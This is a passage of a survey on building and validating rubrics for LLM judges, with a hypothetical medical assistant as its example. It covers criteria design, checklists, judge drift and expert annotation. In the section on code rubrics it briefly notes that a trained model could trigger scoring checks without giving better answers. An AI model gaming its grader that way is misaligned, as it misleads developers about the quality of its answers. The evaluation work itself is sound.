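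Softer rules reduce this risk. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a rule that allows an answer to meet one essential criterion only partly, but gives zero if the answer clearly fails one or only partly meets two. In *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of medical second opinions, a critical factual error limits the scores only on criteria that depend on it. For example, if the treatment plan is based on the error, the plan can score no higher than 1, however well organised it is.

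For the medical assistant, the best choice is probably a very short list of mandatory criteria, covering only failures that would make the doctors reject an answer. Developers can then report the share of answers that fail at least one of these criteria separately from the average weighted score, so that neither figure hides the other.

### Reviewing the rubric and the model's draft

In *Xpertbench*, at least one other expert in the same field reviews each rubric. The reviewer checks whether every criterion is correct, clear, limited to one requirement and sensibly weighted, and sends the rubric back until the writer has fixed any problems. Senior experts also spot-check about 30% of the tasks. The published paper still has a mismatch in its education example, which pairs the dialogue between Confucius and Socrates with a rubric for a lesson on reading digital clocks. This is probably a copying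 error, since the same task appears under humanities with a rubric that fits.

A reviewer who sees a finished rubric may miss what it leaves out. In *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), two people wrote each rubric independently, without seeing any answers, and a senior reviewer merged the two versions. Comparing separate versions reveals omissions, but the reviewer kept only criteria with consensus, which could remove a valid point that just one person had thought of. It would be safer for the two writers to discuss such a point before the reviewer drops it.

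Omissions are a bigger worry when experts start from a model's draft, because they may correct the criteria in front of them without asking what else they would have written. Sharma and colleagues had people write every criterion from scratch for this reason. Writing criteria by hand takes a lot of work, which is why developers want a model to write the first draft. Sharma and colleagues' benchmark of 101 questions took more than 2,800 hours to build, or about 28 hours per question. OpenAI's HealthBench needed 262 physicians to write 48,562 criteria, according to Chen and colleagues.

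*RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) includes an example of what such a draft can lack. A woman in labour at a small rural health post asks what to do if there are complications. The physicians' rubric covers specific measures, such as massaging the uterus if she bleeds heavily after the birth. It also penalises advice to perform manoeuvres that she can't do on herself while in labour. The draft by Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, consists mostly of general points, such as recommending a transfer and not downplaying the urgency. Nearly all of them are sensible, so a busy physician could approve them one by one without noticing the gaps.

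Zhang and colleagues had LLM judges pick the better of two answers in 1,147 pairs, using either a rubric the judges had written themselves or one written by people. The judges picked correctly about 27 percentage points more often with the human rubrics. The researchers attribute this gap mainly to unstated requirements, such as the need for rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people. They deliberately chose hard pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer or better formatted, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary answers.

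These studies show that models' drafts are incomplete, but they don't show how often experts repair them. *Xpertbench* doesn't report how many of the drafted criteria its experts changed. *EvidenceAgentBench* should provide some evidence, because it plans to publish how many criteria the physicians kept, edited and deleted in their review. Even *Rubricon* (2026), which presents a method for generating better rubrics automatically, recommends that human experts always review and improve the results.

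As a simple precaution, experts can write down their main requirements before opening the draft. Maloo worked in a similar order, first recording how an expert would reason about the task and which mistakes were likely. At least three models then drafted criteria from these notes, and Maloo chose among them. If an answer containing the predicted mistakes could still meet all the mandatory criteria, the rubric was too easy.

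### Edits, examples and separate prompts

A rubric that works for experts may need changes before an LLM judge can use it well. Huynh and colleagues tested several such changes on school essays that people had already scored, using GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, both now old models, as judges. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 if two sets of scores order every pair of essays the same way and −1 if they order every pair oppositely.

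The essays answered three different questions, with four or five traits to score for each and 13 in total. The judges scored the traits all in one prompt, then each in a separate prompt. In a third, edited version, the separate prompts also included background on the assignment and three example essays with high, medium and low scores. The results for two of the traits show how differently the judges responded:

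| Trait | Judge | One prompt | Separate prompts | Separate, with context and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word choice (persuasive essay) | GPT-4o | 0.439 | 0.452 | 0.554 |
| Word choice (persuasive essay) | Llama | 0.527 | 0.547 | 0.507 |
| Content (essay about a text) | GPT-4o | 0.652 | 0.610 | 0.676 |
| Content (essay about a text) | Llama | 0.648 | 0.680 | 0.694 |

GPT-4o agreed best with the human scores on all 13 traits when it had the edited version, although the smallest gain was 0.002. For Llama, the edited version beat plain separate prompts on only five traits, and it was significantly worse on three traits of the persuasive essay. Developers therefore can't assume that an edit that helps one judge will help another. The edited version added both context and examples, so readers can't tell which made the difference.

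Separate prompts were better than a single prompt on 12 of the 13 traits for Llama, but on only eight for GPT-4o. The advantage was much larger when the judges used a list of yes-or-no questions to check whether AI-written answers had followed instructions. GPT-4o's agreement with experts was 0.464 when it answered each question separately and 0.167 when it answered them all at once, with a strong bias towards "yes". But separate prompts cost more, because an average *Xpertbench* rubric would need 17 of them for every answer.

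Agreement among the experts mattered even more. In the same instruction-following test, GPT-4o's agreement with the experts' average overall score was 0.792 when all three experts gave the same score, but 0.220 when all three gave different scores. If experts can't agree on how to apply a criterion, they should rewrite it before anyone tries to improve the judge.

### How specific the criteria should be

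A team could save a lot of work by using the same criteria for every question, so it matters how much accuracy that would cost. Dhole tested this on HealthBench, using judges of several sizes from the Qwen family and human-written criteria at four levels of detail:

- no rubric, with the judge giving one overall score
- five broad criteria for all questions, such as accuracy and completeness
- 37 narrower criteria, each of which applies to many questions
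- criteria written for the particular question

The judges had to score a good answer higher than a bad one, and they did this most accurately with the question-specific criteria. The 37 shared criteria also worked better than no rubric. The judges often marked both answers as meeting the broader criteria, which produced many ties.

The test probably exaggerates the advantage of specific criteria. Physicians wrote the good answers, but a model wrote the bad ones, with instructions to satisfy the rubrics of other, randomly chosen questions. A bad answer to the warfarin question might cover points that belong in advice about a rash. It would almost certainly fail criteria about ibuprofen and bleeding, but it could still seem clear and complete. A real assistant's mistakes are usually closer to the topic, and the test doesn't show how much specific criteria help to catch those.

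For an assistant that answers thousands of different questions, a mix of shared and specific criteria may be more practical. The doctors could write shared criteria for clarity and emergency advice, and add specific ones for common or dangerous topics such as blood thinners. *ClinConsensus* uses both kinds, with more case-specific criteria for complex cases.

### When a checklist loses the overall judgement

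An answer can meet every criterion and still be poor. It might advise against ibuprofen, explain the bleeding risk and describe the emergency signs, but bury this in ten paragraphs about the history of painkillers. Experts notice how the parts of an answer work together, which separate yes-or-no items may not capture.

Huynh and colleagues found evidence of this in the instruction-following test, where the same experts gave each answer an overall score and went through its checklist. The share of items an answer met agreed only moderately with its overall score (tau of 0.53–0.55). GPT-4o's own overall scores were also closer to the experts' overall scores (0.536) than its checklist results were (0.474 at best). One likely reason is that the checklist counted every item equally, while the experts probably cared more about some items than others. Better weights might therefore recover some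 of the lost agreement.

The essay results depended on a different way of combining scores, in which one essay counted as better only if it scored at least as high on every trait and higher on at least one. A disagreement about a single trait could therefore change the result for a pair. On the persuasive essay, GPT-4o's combined trait scores matched the human overall scores less well than its single overall score did. Llama did slightly better with separate traits on one of the three essay questions, so scoring traits separately doesn't always make the results worse.

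Some qualities are also harder to turn into clear rubric items. In *HelpBench* (2026), a test of advice on privacy, safety and security, the judge's scores correlated with the researchers' scores at 0.96 on factual criteria, but at 0.78 on criteria about how the advice was delivered. The researchers consider the delivery criteria more subjective and think both they and the judge may have applied them inconsistently.

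Experts can keep an overall score alongside the checklist, as the physicians in *AI Consilium* do. When an answer does well on the checklist but gets a low overall score, they should look for a missing criterion or a weight that is too small. If they find neither, the low score may reflect a quality such as tone or organisation that is better left as a single judgement, with a description of what earns each score.

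## Fixing the rubric before the judge applies it

A judge may interpret even a carefully written rubric differently from one answer to the next. Developers can reduce this variation by settling more of the interpretation in advance. RULERS (Hong et al.) does this by having a language model write a fixed checklist before any scoring begins.

### Converting the rubric into a checklist

One of the test sets for RULERS, ASAP 2.0, consists of student essays that people scored from 1 to 6. Its official rubric describes each score in general terms. An essay that earns a 4, for example, shows "adequate mastery" but may have lapses. RULERS turned this rubric into 20 checklist items under four dimensions: the writer's position, evidence, organisation and language. One item is "States a clear position responding to the prompt". The checklist also contains short descriptions of the score levels for each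 dimension and rules about what the judge must quote as evidence.

Hong and colleagues prompt the model to convert the rubric into a checklist that covers all its main ideas without inventing a new scoring system. They repeated the conversion three times for each test set. Only one of the 60 essay items had no basis in the official rubric, and the other test sets had none. But the three checklists could differ a lot. For a rubric on summaries, the number of items requiring a quoted sentence as evidence averaged 11.7 out of 20, with a standard deviation of 7.2. Developers should therefore keep a single checklist and ask the experts to check it, because a mistake in it would affect every score.

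A program then saves the checklist and calculates its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character. Matching hashes show that two sets of scores came from the same checklist. The judge may still interpret the checklist inconsistently, because it has to decide whether each essay's position is clear.

### Calculating the score and checking the evidence

The judge gives each item 0 if the quality is absent, 1 if it is partly present and 2 if it is clearly present. A program, rather than the judge, then calculates the score for each dimension:

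*s* = round(1 + (*S* − 1)*μ*)

*S* is the highest score on the scale, and *μ* is the share of available points that the judge awarded. If the judge gives the four items in a dimension 2, 1, 2 and 0, they total 5 of 8 points, so *μ* is 0.625. On a scale from 1 to 6, the result is 1 + 5 × 0.625 = 4.125, which rounds to 4. Every item in a dimension counts equally, so developers of a medical assistant would have to change the formula to make an emergency warning mandatory or give it more weight.

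The judge must also quote the text, with two quotations for each dimension in the ASAP 2.0 checklist. A program checks that each quotation appears word for word in the sentence the judge cites. If a dimension has too few valid quotations, the program keeps that dimension's score below a set threshold, so the judge can't justify a high score with invented quotations. With a threshold of 4, the dimension in the example would drop from 4 to 3.

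When a quality doesn't show in a single sentence, the judge can cite a paragraph or write a short diagnosis supported by several passages. For the most subjective items, it can report lower confidence or flag them for human review.

The program can confirm that a quotation is real but not that it supports the verdict. In Hong and colleagues' example of the method, the judge gave a student's persuasive essay 1 out of 2 for putting its reasons in a coherent order. As evidence, it cited the student's promise of "a few different reasons", which doesn't show how those reasons are ordered. The essay's final score still matched the human score of 4.

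The program also cannot catch something the judge overlooks. If the judge misses an emergency warning and gives that item 0, there is no quotation to check. Exact matching can reject a genuine quotation because of a small formatting difference.

### Agreement with human graders

Hong and colleagues compared RULERS with four other methods on four sets of human-scored texts: ASAP 2.0, essays by learners of English (DREsS), summaries (SummHF) and short texts based on structured data (WebNLG). The table shows quadratic weighted kappa with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every method used the same kind of score mapping, fitted on 200 human-scored texts.

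| Method | ASAP 2.0 | DREsS | SummHF | WebNLG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 0.541 | 0.345 | 0.366 | 0.561 |
| Each dimension scored separately | 0.496 | 0.338 | 0.090 | 0.574 |
| Evidence extracted first, then scored | 0.470 | 0.244 | 0.066 | 0.565 |
| Checklist without quotation checks | 0.546 | 0.328 | 0.389 | 0.582 |
| RULERS | 0.708 | 0.529 | 0.398 | 0.614 |
| Standard error for RULERS | 0.006 | 0.020 | 0.031 | 0.029 |

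RULERS was clearly ahead on both sets of essays. On summaries, its lead over the simpler checklist was only 0.009, well within the standard error, and on WebNLG the lead was about one standard error. It also used more than three times as many tokens (the word fragments that providers charge for) per summary as the simpler checklist.

With only 50 human-scored texts for the score mapping, the method did not always come first. The single overall score did better on summaries (0.362 against 0.281), and the simpler checklist did better on WebNLG (0.606 against 0.582). A team with few annotations may therefore gain little from the method's extra steps unless its task resembles essay grading.

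RULERS also tests GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1 as judges. On ASAP 2.0, its kappa was between 0.68 and 0.73 with every judge. On summaries, kappa ranged from 0.15 with the 8-billion-parameter Llama to 0.40 with the 70-billion-parameter one. All these models are now old, and a current model might interpret an ordinary rubric well enough to reduce RULERS's advantage.

Hong and colleagues removed the stages one at a time to find out what each contributed. They did this in a different run, so the figures for the full method differ slightly from those above.

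| Version | ASAP 2.0 | DREsS | SummHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.728 | 0.521 | 0.337 |
| Without the locked checklist | 0.699 | 0.481 | 0.314 |
| Without evidence checks | 0.690 | 0.470 | 0.328 |

Both stages seem to help with essays. The differences on summaries are smaller than the standard error of about 0.03, so they could be due to chance. Removing the score mapping lowered agreement much more than removing either of these stages, so a locked rubric on its own explains only a small part of the method's success.

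### Rewording the rubric

A judge that follows the experts' standard should give nearly the same scores if someone rewords the rubric without changing its meaning. Hong and colleagues tested this by paraphrasing each rubric and, separately, by reversing its score levels to run from lowest to highest. The reversed order sharply reduced agreement with human graders for two of the other methods, especially on ASAP 2.0. It had little effect on RULERS, probably because RULERS converts the rubric to a checklist, so the judge no longer works from the original list of levels.

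Rewording a rubric can also change how lenient judges are relative to each other. *LLM Judges as Raters* ranked models from most lenient to strictest, then ranked them again with a paraphrased rubric. The two rankings were very similar for Portuguese essays (a Kendall's tau of 0.89) but much less so for English ones (0.56). This difference may come from the rubrics rather than the language, because the Portuguese rubric had five dimensions while the English rubrics asked for a single overall score. Either way, developers who reword a rubric should test their judge again.

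### Grading criteria together or separately

RULERS puts the whole checklist in one prompt, which is cheaper than a separate prompt for each item. But the judge's verdict on one item may then depend on the others. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) calls this "rubric interference". A judge *M* is free of it if

*M*(*c*, *R*)[*r*] = *M*(*c*, *R*′)[*r*]

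for any two sets of criteria *R* and *R*′ that both contain the criterion *r*. Each side of the equation is the judge's verdict on *r* for the same conversation *c*. For example, the verdict on the emergency warning should be the same whether or not the prompt also asks about clarity.

Interference seems to affect smaller judges more. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), grading all criteria together reduced accuracy in seven of eight settings. It made Qwen2.5-3B, a very small model, more likely to mark criteria as met, and the size of this effect depended on a criterion's position in the list. GPT-OSS-20B's grading changed much less. This fits the essay results of Huynh and colleagues, in which separate prompts helped Llama more consistently than GPT-4o.

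Grading all dimensions together can also produce a halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises the score on every dimension. A well-written answer might get a high safety score because it reads smoothly. *LLM Judges as Raters* measured this effect as the correlation that remained between a judge's scores on different dimensions after controlling for essay quality. When six inexpensive judges scored each dimension in a separate call, the median correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, although one judge did not improve. People show the same effect, and on two sets of essays that trained graders had also scored, no judge had a stronger halo than the more affected of the two human graders.

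A reasonable compromise for the medical assistant would be to grade the mandatory safety criteria in separate calls and the rest together.

### Default settings and panels of judges

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents open-source software that makes these choices explicit. By default, the software grades each criterion in its own call, shuffles the order of the answer options and requires a reason for every verdict. It also lets the judge answer "cannot assess", and developers must then decide how to count that verdict.

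Suppose an answer meets the warfarin criteria worth 10 and 4 points, but its emergency warning, worth 6, is so vague that the judge marks it "cannot assess". In their tests, the researchers left such criteria out of the score, which would give this answer 14/14, or 1.00. If the developers counted the warning as unmet, the answer would score 14/20, or 0.70. Leaving out a safety criterion can make a doubtful answer look perfect, so it would be safer to send the answer to a doctor.

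Rao and Callison-Burch tested the settings on 80 chatbot conversations with six criteria each. The table shows how often three judges matched the reference labels and how many percentage points each change added to or subtracted from that rate.

| Setting | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4 nano | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 60.4% | 51.0% | 19.4% |
| Without shuffling | −0.4 | −4.3 | +4.6 |
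| Several runs of the same judge | up to +1.1 | −2.0 to −4.1 | +2.1 to +5.4 |

The choice of judge mattered far more than the settings, and no setting helped all three judges. A majority vote of the three models matched the labels 57.1% of the time, which was worse than Gemini alone. The researchers ran each configuration only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. A language model wrote both the conversations and the labels, so the results don't show how well the judges would match experts under any of these settings.

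Panels help most when their members make different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three LLM judges with two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer but no explanation. The comparison used 5,003 pairs of outputs and criteria that people had already graded. When the decision model Jev was wrong but highly confident, the LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 50%.

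The researchers then simulated a system in which Jev graded everything and passed its least certain verdicts to an LLM judge. This improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even when they chose the cut-off with hindsight. Some of the errors the judges share may come from their rubrics. On criteria with several levels, the human graders had followed each benchmark's own guidelines, while all the judges used rubrics the researchers had written. If the judges' rubric differs from the experts' standard, another judge with the same rubric will probably repeat the mistake.

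Jev's main advantage was its price. It graded all the outputs for about six cents, while the LLM judges cost 29 to 325 times as much when they graded one criterion at a time. But because Jev doesn't give reasons or quote evidence, developers can't check its verdicts the way RULERS does.

### Rubrics written as code

Converting a rubric into code removes the judge's interpretation from scoring. *ExecRubrics* (Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein, 2026) used language models to translate each criterion into a Python function once. The functions then scored every answer without a language model. Code can also handle conditions that a simple weighted list of criteria can't. If a patient mentions a penicillin allergy, for example, a function can reward answers that recommend other antibiotics and penalise those that recommend amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, without a warning.

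The researchers tested whether the code gave the better of two answers a higher score. Three models each wrote three versions of the code, two of which could use existing text-processing tools. The tests covered medical answers (HealthBench), arguments (ArgQuality) and general assistant replies (HelpSteer).

| Method | HealthBench | ArgQuality | HelpSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rubric with Qwen3-30B as judge | 52% | 76% | 62% |
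| Code, range over nine versions | 40–53% | 67–91% | 58–75% |
| GPT-5.5 without a rubric | 64% | 90% | 79% |

The fastest code took about 0.009 seconds per evaluation, compared with 1.7 seconds for the written rubric. On arguments and assistant replies, the best versions came close to GPT-5.5 or slightly beat it. But nobody would know in advance which of the nine versions was best, and a different one scored highest on each test.

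The medical results were poor, with five of the nine versions doing worse than the 50% expected by chance. The written rubric was hardly better, perhaps because it used the same broad criteria for every question. Medical advice is also hard to check by matching words. A function that looks for "emergency" near "headache" would miss "call an ambulance if the pain is sudden" and might reward "a headache is not an emergency".

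Scoring code repeats its mistakes on every answer. One medical scoring function written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a stated maximum of 20 points, but its parts added up to 19, so even a perfect answer would lose a point. Dhole and colleagues also warn that a model trained to score well could learn to trigger the code's checks without giving a better answer. Code is better suited to requirements that leave little room for interpretation, such as a word limit or a correct total.

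### Small judges and structured rubrics

A detailed rubric helps only if the judge can apply it. In *LLMs as Judges for Domain-Specific Text*, Benzine, Sengupta and colleagues tested this on short reports about oil and gas drilling. The judge scored how similar a generated sentence was to a reference. In one example, the generated sentence looked like the reference but had the wrong numbers. It described a 12½-inch drilling tool working between 6,250 and 6,350 feet, while the reference gave 12¼ inches and 6,213 to 6,401 feet.

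The researchers compared three ways of scoring:

- a simple prompt that asked for one score
- eight weighted criteria, with the judge calculating the total
- the same eight criteria, with a program calculating the total

*LLMs as Judges for Domain-Specific Text* used a rubric that gave the main drilling operation a weight of 50% and minor details 6.25%. Only models with at least 70 billion parameters reliably tracked the technical requirements, and these models did better with the structured prompts than with the simple one. Small judges failed to track numbers and terminology even with the full rubric. They also misapplied the weights, and the researchers think the extra structure made their errors worse by "locking in" wrong verdicts on individual criteria.

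Benzine and colleagues recommend leaving the arithmetic to a program, as RULERS does. That prevents mistakes in the total, but it can't correct a judge that accepts 12½ inches as a match for 12¼. Hong and colleagues suggest that a locked checklist lets smaller models rival larger ones. Their results on essays support this, but the drilling study and their own results for Llama 3.1 8B on summaries suggest it doesn't hold for every task.

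### Keeping the judge fixed as well

Scores can change under a fixed rubric if the provider updates the model. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) examined LLM reviews of scientific papers. A rule that flagged every paper rated below 3 would have flagged 4 of 22 papers with Claude Opus 4.6 as the reviewer, but 21 of 24 with Opus 5.5.

*LLM Judges as Raters* compared five pairs of older and newer models, each pair from the same provider. Average essay scores differed by 19 to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale, and the newer model was stricter in three pairs and more lenient in two. So developers should record the model's version and settings along with the rubric's hash. They can't always keep using the old version, however, because providers can withdraw it, as one did with a judge during the study.

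When the model has to change, regrading some of the same outputs can reveal a shift in the grades. In simulations, 20 essays were usually enough to detect four of the five changes, but detecting the smallest one took about 100.

### When grading changes the experts' standard

The main objection to fixing a rubric early is that experts may not know their standard until they start grading. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues observed nine programmers setting up automatic checks for a language model's outputs on a task of extracting names, such as those of companies, from 100 tweets. The programmers chose criteria, graded some outputs and then saw how well the automatic checks matched their grades.

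Five of the nine participants changed their criteria as they graded, which the researchers call "criteria drift". They wanted new criteria when they saw unexpected kinds of errors, and they also reinterpreted existing ones. Two had required every item in the model's list to be a proper noun, but after seeing several outputs, they wanted to accept lists in which most items were. Another, unsure whether the model should be allowed to copy names from hashtags, said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

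People need criteria to grade outputs, but they also need to grade outputs to discover their criteria. One participant gave an output a bad grade to be consistent with earlier grades, despite no longer thinking it was bad. Calibrating a judge on those grades would have taught it a standard the participant had already abandoned.

The study was small, and its participants were programmers with a fairly simple task. But *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found that domain experts also adapted and expanded their criteria after seeing outputs. It raises the question of whether such changes are improvements or only reactions to the outputs people happened to see. In the case of the proper-noun rule, the participants may have realised that their first rule was needlessly strict, or they may have lowered their standard to suit what the model could do.

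Developers could avoid the second problem by having experts write the rubric without seeing any answers, as Zhang and colleagues did for *RubricBench*. But then the experts might miss errors they hadn't imagined. It is probably better to let them change the rubric during a trial round and keep a record of each version. One of Shankar and colleagues' participants suggested that everyone look at 20 examples before choosing criteria.

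For the medical assistant, the doctors could grade 20 answers with a draft rubric and discuss any criterion they wanted to change. Suppose several answers include "see a doctor if the headache gets worse", and the draft doesn't specify whether this counts as an emergency warning. The doctors might decide that it doesn't, because someone with a bleed in the brain could wait too long. That reason is about the danger to patients, so it would apply to any assistant. If they instead accepted the phrase because most answers used it, they would be adapting their standard to the assistant.

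Each change should produce a new version of the rubric with its own hash, and the doctors should regrade any earlier answers that the change affects. They can keep revising the rubric while the developers work on the judge, but they have to freeze it before anyone tests the judge on the held-out set. If that test reveals a missing criterion, the doctors can still add it, but the developers would then need a new held-out set because the old one would have helped shape the rubric.

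## Collecting a small set of expert annotations

Once the doctors have a rubric, they need to score some real answers with it. Google's *Build an expert judge*, a guide on the Chrome developer website, describes a simple way to do this, using the example of an app that writes mottos and picks colour palettes for companies. Brand designers agree on a rubric, mark 30 to 50 of the app's outputs as pass or fail, and write a reason for each verdict. Google argues that 30 careful labels from a specialist are far better than 300 from non-experts.

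Fifty expert labels are enough to identify a judge that passes nearly everything. Whether developers can learn more from the labels depends on which outputs the experts score and how.

### Choosing the outputs

If the medical assistant is good, a random sample of its answers will contain few bad ones. A mistake that occurs in 2% of answers has a 36% chance of being absent from a random sample of 50 (0.98⁵⁰ = 0.36). If it is absent, the developers can't use the sample to test whether the judge catches it.

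Kappa also becomes unstable when nearly every answer passes. Suppose the doctors fail two of 50 answers and the judge also fails two. Kappa is 0.48 if they fail one answer in common, but −0.04 if they fail none in common. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) tested how well a language model extracts legal issues from court judgments. Two annotators' scores were within one point of each other at least 89% of the time on every dimension, but the researchers considered kappa uninformative because most items had the same score.

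Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues (2026) chose their sample more deliberately for *PatientAgentBench*, which uses LLM judges to score AI agents that talk to simulated patients, book appointments and handle prescriptions. To check the judges, they picked 75 conversations spread across the models, the rubric's dimensions and all five score levels, giving priority to the lowest and highest scores. Clinicians probably agree more easily on such extremes, so the judges may have looked slightly better than they would on ordinary conversations.

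*The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery in Google's Gemini models, selected 73 responses on which the judge's repeated votes were split. Such cases are good for finding unclear criteria, but a sample of only these cases leaves out the errors a judge makes consistently.

For the medical assistant, the doctors could score 100 answers. Developers might choose 60 at random from real use and select the other 40 to include answers about blood thinners, answers close to the judge's pass mark, and answers from other assistants, since a judge tuned on one assistant's typical mistakes may miss another's. If a dangerous mistake is too rare to find, developers can create it by deleting the emergency warning from a good answer, although real mistakes may be harder to spot than created ones.

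Developers should record how they chose each answer, because adding failures to the sample changes the agreement statistics. In the 50-answer example, the experts failed 34% of the answers and the judge's kappa was 0.53. If experts would fail only 5% of answers in real use, the same judge, with the same sensitivity and specificity, would have a kappa of about 0.31. The record also helps developers when they later correct their results for the judge's errors.

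### Blind scores and written reasons

The clinicians in *PatientAgentBench* worked in an interface that hid the judges' scores and the models' names. Otherwise a clinician might score a well-known model more generously or move a score closer to the judge's. Three of the eight clinicians scored the clinical dimensions, such as safety, and the other five scored the operational ones, such as whether the agent completed the task.

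Experts should also score each criterion separately, so that developers can see which ones the judge got wrong. Two experts can still give the same score for different reasons. For example, one doctor may reject an emergency warning because it doesn't mention sudden pain, and another because it tells the patient to see a doctor within a week. Experts should therefore add a short rationale that quotes the deciding words or names what is missing. They should write it while they score, since they may not remember their reasons when a developer asks weeks later why the judge disagreed.

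Before the real scoring, Vatanparvar and colleagues had clinicians practise on other conversations in three rounds. The clinicians first scored too generously and then overcorrected, so the researchers gave them guides and examples. By the last round, only two major disagreements remained. However, the researchers compared the clinicians' practice scores with the LLM judges' scores after each round, which may have moved the clinicians' scores closer to the judges'. In the main study, the judges' scores were within one point of the clinicians' average in 79–93% of conversations, depending on the dimension. It would be safer to compare experts' practice scores only with each other's.

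### Letting experts correct a model's labels

Google's guide suggests having a language model write the first labels and reasons and having experts check and fix them, which it says is faster than judging from scratch.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this idea with 410 crowdworkers. In the main experiment, the workers labelled the themes in 200 excerpts from conversations about Covid vaccination in New York. Those who worked alone took 54 seconds per excerpt on average, while those who saw a model's suggestions took 66 to 91 seconds, although they spent some of that time answering an extra question about the suggestions.

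GPT-4's suggestions also changed the workers' answers. The researchers treated the workers' majority vote as correct and compared GPT-4's labels with it using the F1 score. F1 accounts for both missed and false labels, and a perfect match scores 1. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against workers who had not seen its suggestions and 0.79 against workers who had, although its own labels were the same both times. A developer who tests a judge on labels drafted by the same model could see a similar rise in its score without any change in the judge.

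AI suggestions can sway specialists too, although crowdworkers may be easier to sway and the themes left room for interpretation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. Wrong suggestions cut the share of mammograms rated correctly from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The experiment may exaggerate the everyday effect, because the first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

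The time saved therefore isn't worth the risk for a held-out set. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which labels text by the traits of its speakers, uses a better procedure. Annotators choose their own labels before seeing the model's, and an expert then reviews the disagreements. This caught some human oversights, such as a missing "vegetarian" label on an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!"

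This method can still make the model look more accurate than it is. The expert never revisits items on which the annotator and the model made the same mistake, so every correction brings the labels closer to the model's. Developers should keep the first, independent labels and report agreement with those as well.

### Using a second expert

Google warns that with one expert, the judge inherits that person's biases. Two experts reveal disagreements, and three can settle a pass-or-fail verdict by majority vote.

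Two experts can score a shared subset of the items, to estimate how well they agree, and divide the rest between them. In *iRULER* (2026), a study of AI feedback on writing, two English tutors both scored 24 essays and divided another 72, so each scored 60 essays instead of 96.

Google suggests that the second expert audit a small part of the first one's work. It is better to hide the first expert's scores from the second, since they could sway the second expert's judgment just as a model's suggestions do. Rao and Callison-Burch's check used a second set of labels for 50 of their 100 test items, made without access to the first set.

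A team with only one expert can check that person's consistency by asking them to score some answers again. Google recommends rescoring a random 10% after a week, which is five answers out of 50. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) also used five repeated questions to check its annotators' consistency. Five repeats can reveal a very inconsistent expert, but they are too few to measure consistency precisely.

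When two doctors disagree, they can compare their reasons, and if they still disagree, a third doctor can decide. The developers should store the original scores with the final one, because otherwise a case that split the doctors will look as certain as one on which they all agreed.

### How often experts disagree

Experts often disagree even when they judge a single criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on whether an answer met a criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, most of which had only two graders. For cases about emergency referrals, the figure was 25.8%. Removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the overall rate by only 0.06 percentage points, so a few eccentric graders weren't the cause. Physicians mostly agreed on clearly good or bad answers and split on borderline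 ones.

Law may be similar, but the evidence is less direct. *LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of Chinese legal questions with 12,337 criteria written by experts. Three legal experts independently scored six models' answers to 50 of the questions. On average, the LLM judge gave the same verdict as an expert on 79.4% of criteria, with a kappa of 0.589. The paper doesn't report how often the three experts agreed with each other, so it isn't clear whether a fourth expert would have agreed with them more often than the judge did.

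The scoring cost about $221, compared with roughly $154,000 for the reference answers and rubrics. That is about 25 cents per expert for each answer, with about 19 criteria to check, so the experts may not have spent long on each verdict.

The lowest agreement was among psychiatrists. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses on eight dimensions. They had a detailed rubric and a 90-minute practice session, and they didn't know which model had written each response. Agreement was measured with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the responses rather than the raters. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, below a common minimum of 0.40.

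The psychiatrists disagreed more on some of the most dangerous topics. Their ratings differed from the group's average by 0.60 points for responses about suicidal thoughts and 0.46 for responses about ADHD.

Agreement is not always this poor in mental health. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from chatbots, two experts had a kappa of 0.80 on how soothing a response was but only 0.40 on a dimension called "Endorse". *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) reports substantial agreement on criteria for responses to people with psychosis. Psychologists and psychiatrists helped write those criteria, but the raters were not specialists. Precise criteria may have raised agreement, or the raters may have had fewer firm views than specialists would.

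### What to do when experts disagree

Google tells developers to keep revising the rubric until the experts' kappa reaches at least 0.61. This is good advice when experts disagree because they read a criterion differently. In the drug-discovery study, five annotators scored the same 30 outputs on whether they stayed within the scope of the question. One annotator marked one output as below target, and another marked 13. The researchers attribute the gap to different readings of the rubric. A clearer description and a few examples might fix this.

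Sometimes the rating scale itself causes disagreement. *CQA-Eval* (2025), a study of long clinical answers, merged "partially agree" with "agree" because the extra option added variation but no useful information. But merging levels tends to raise agreement even when the distinction matters, so the doctors should first check whether they need it.

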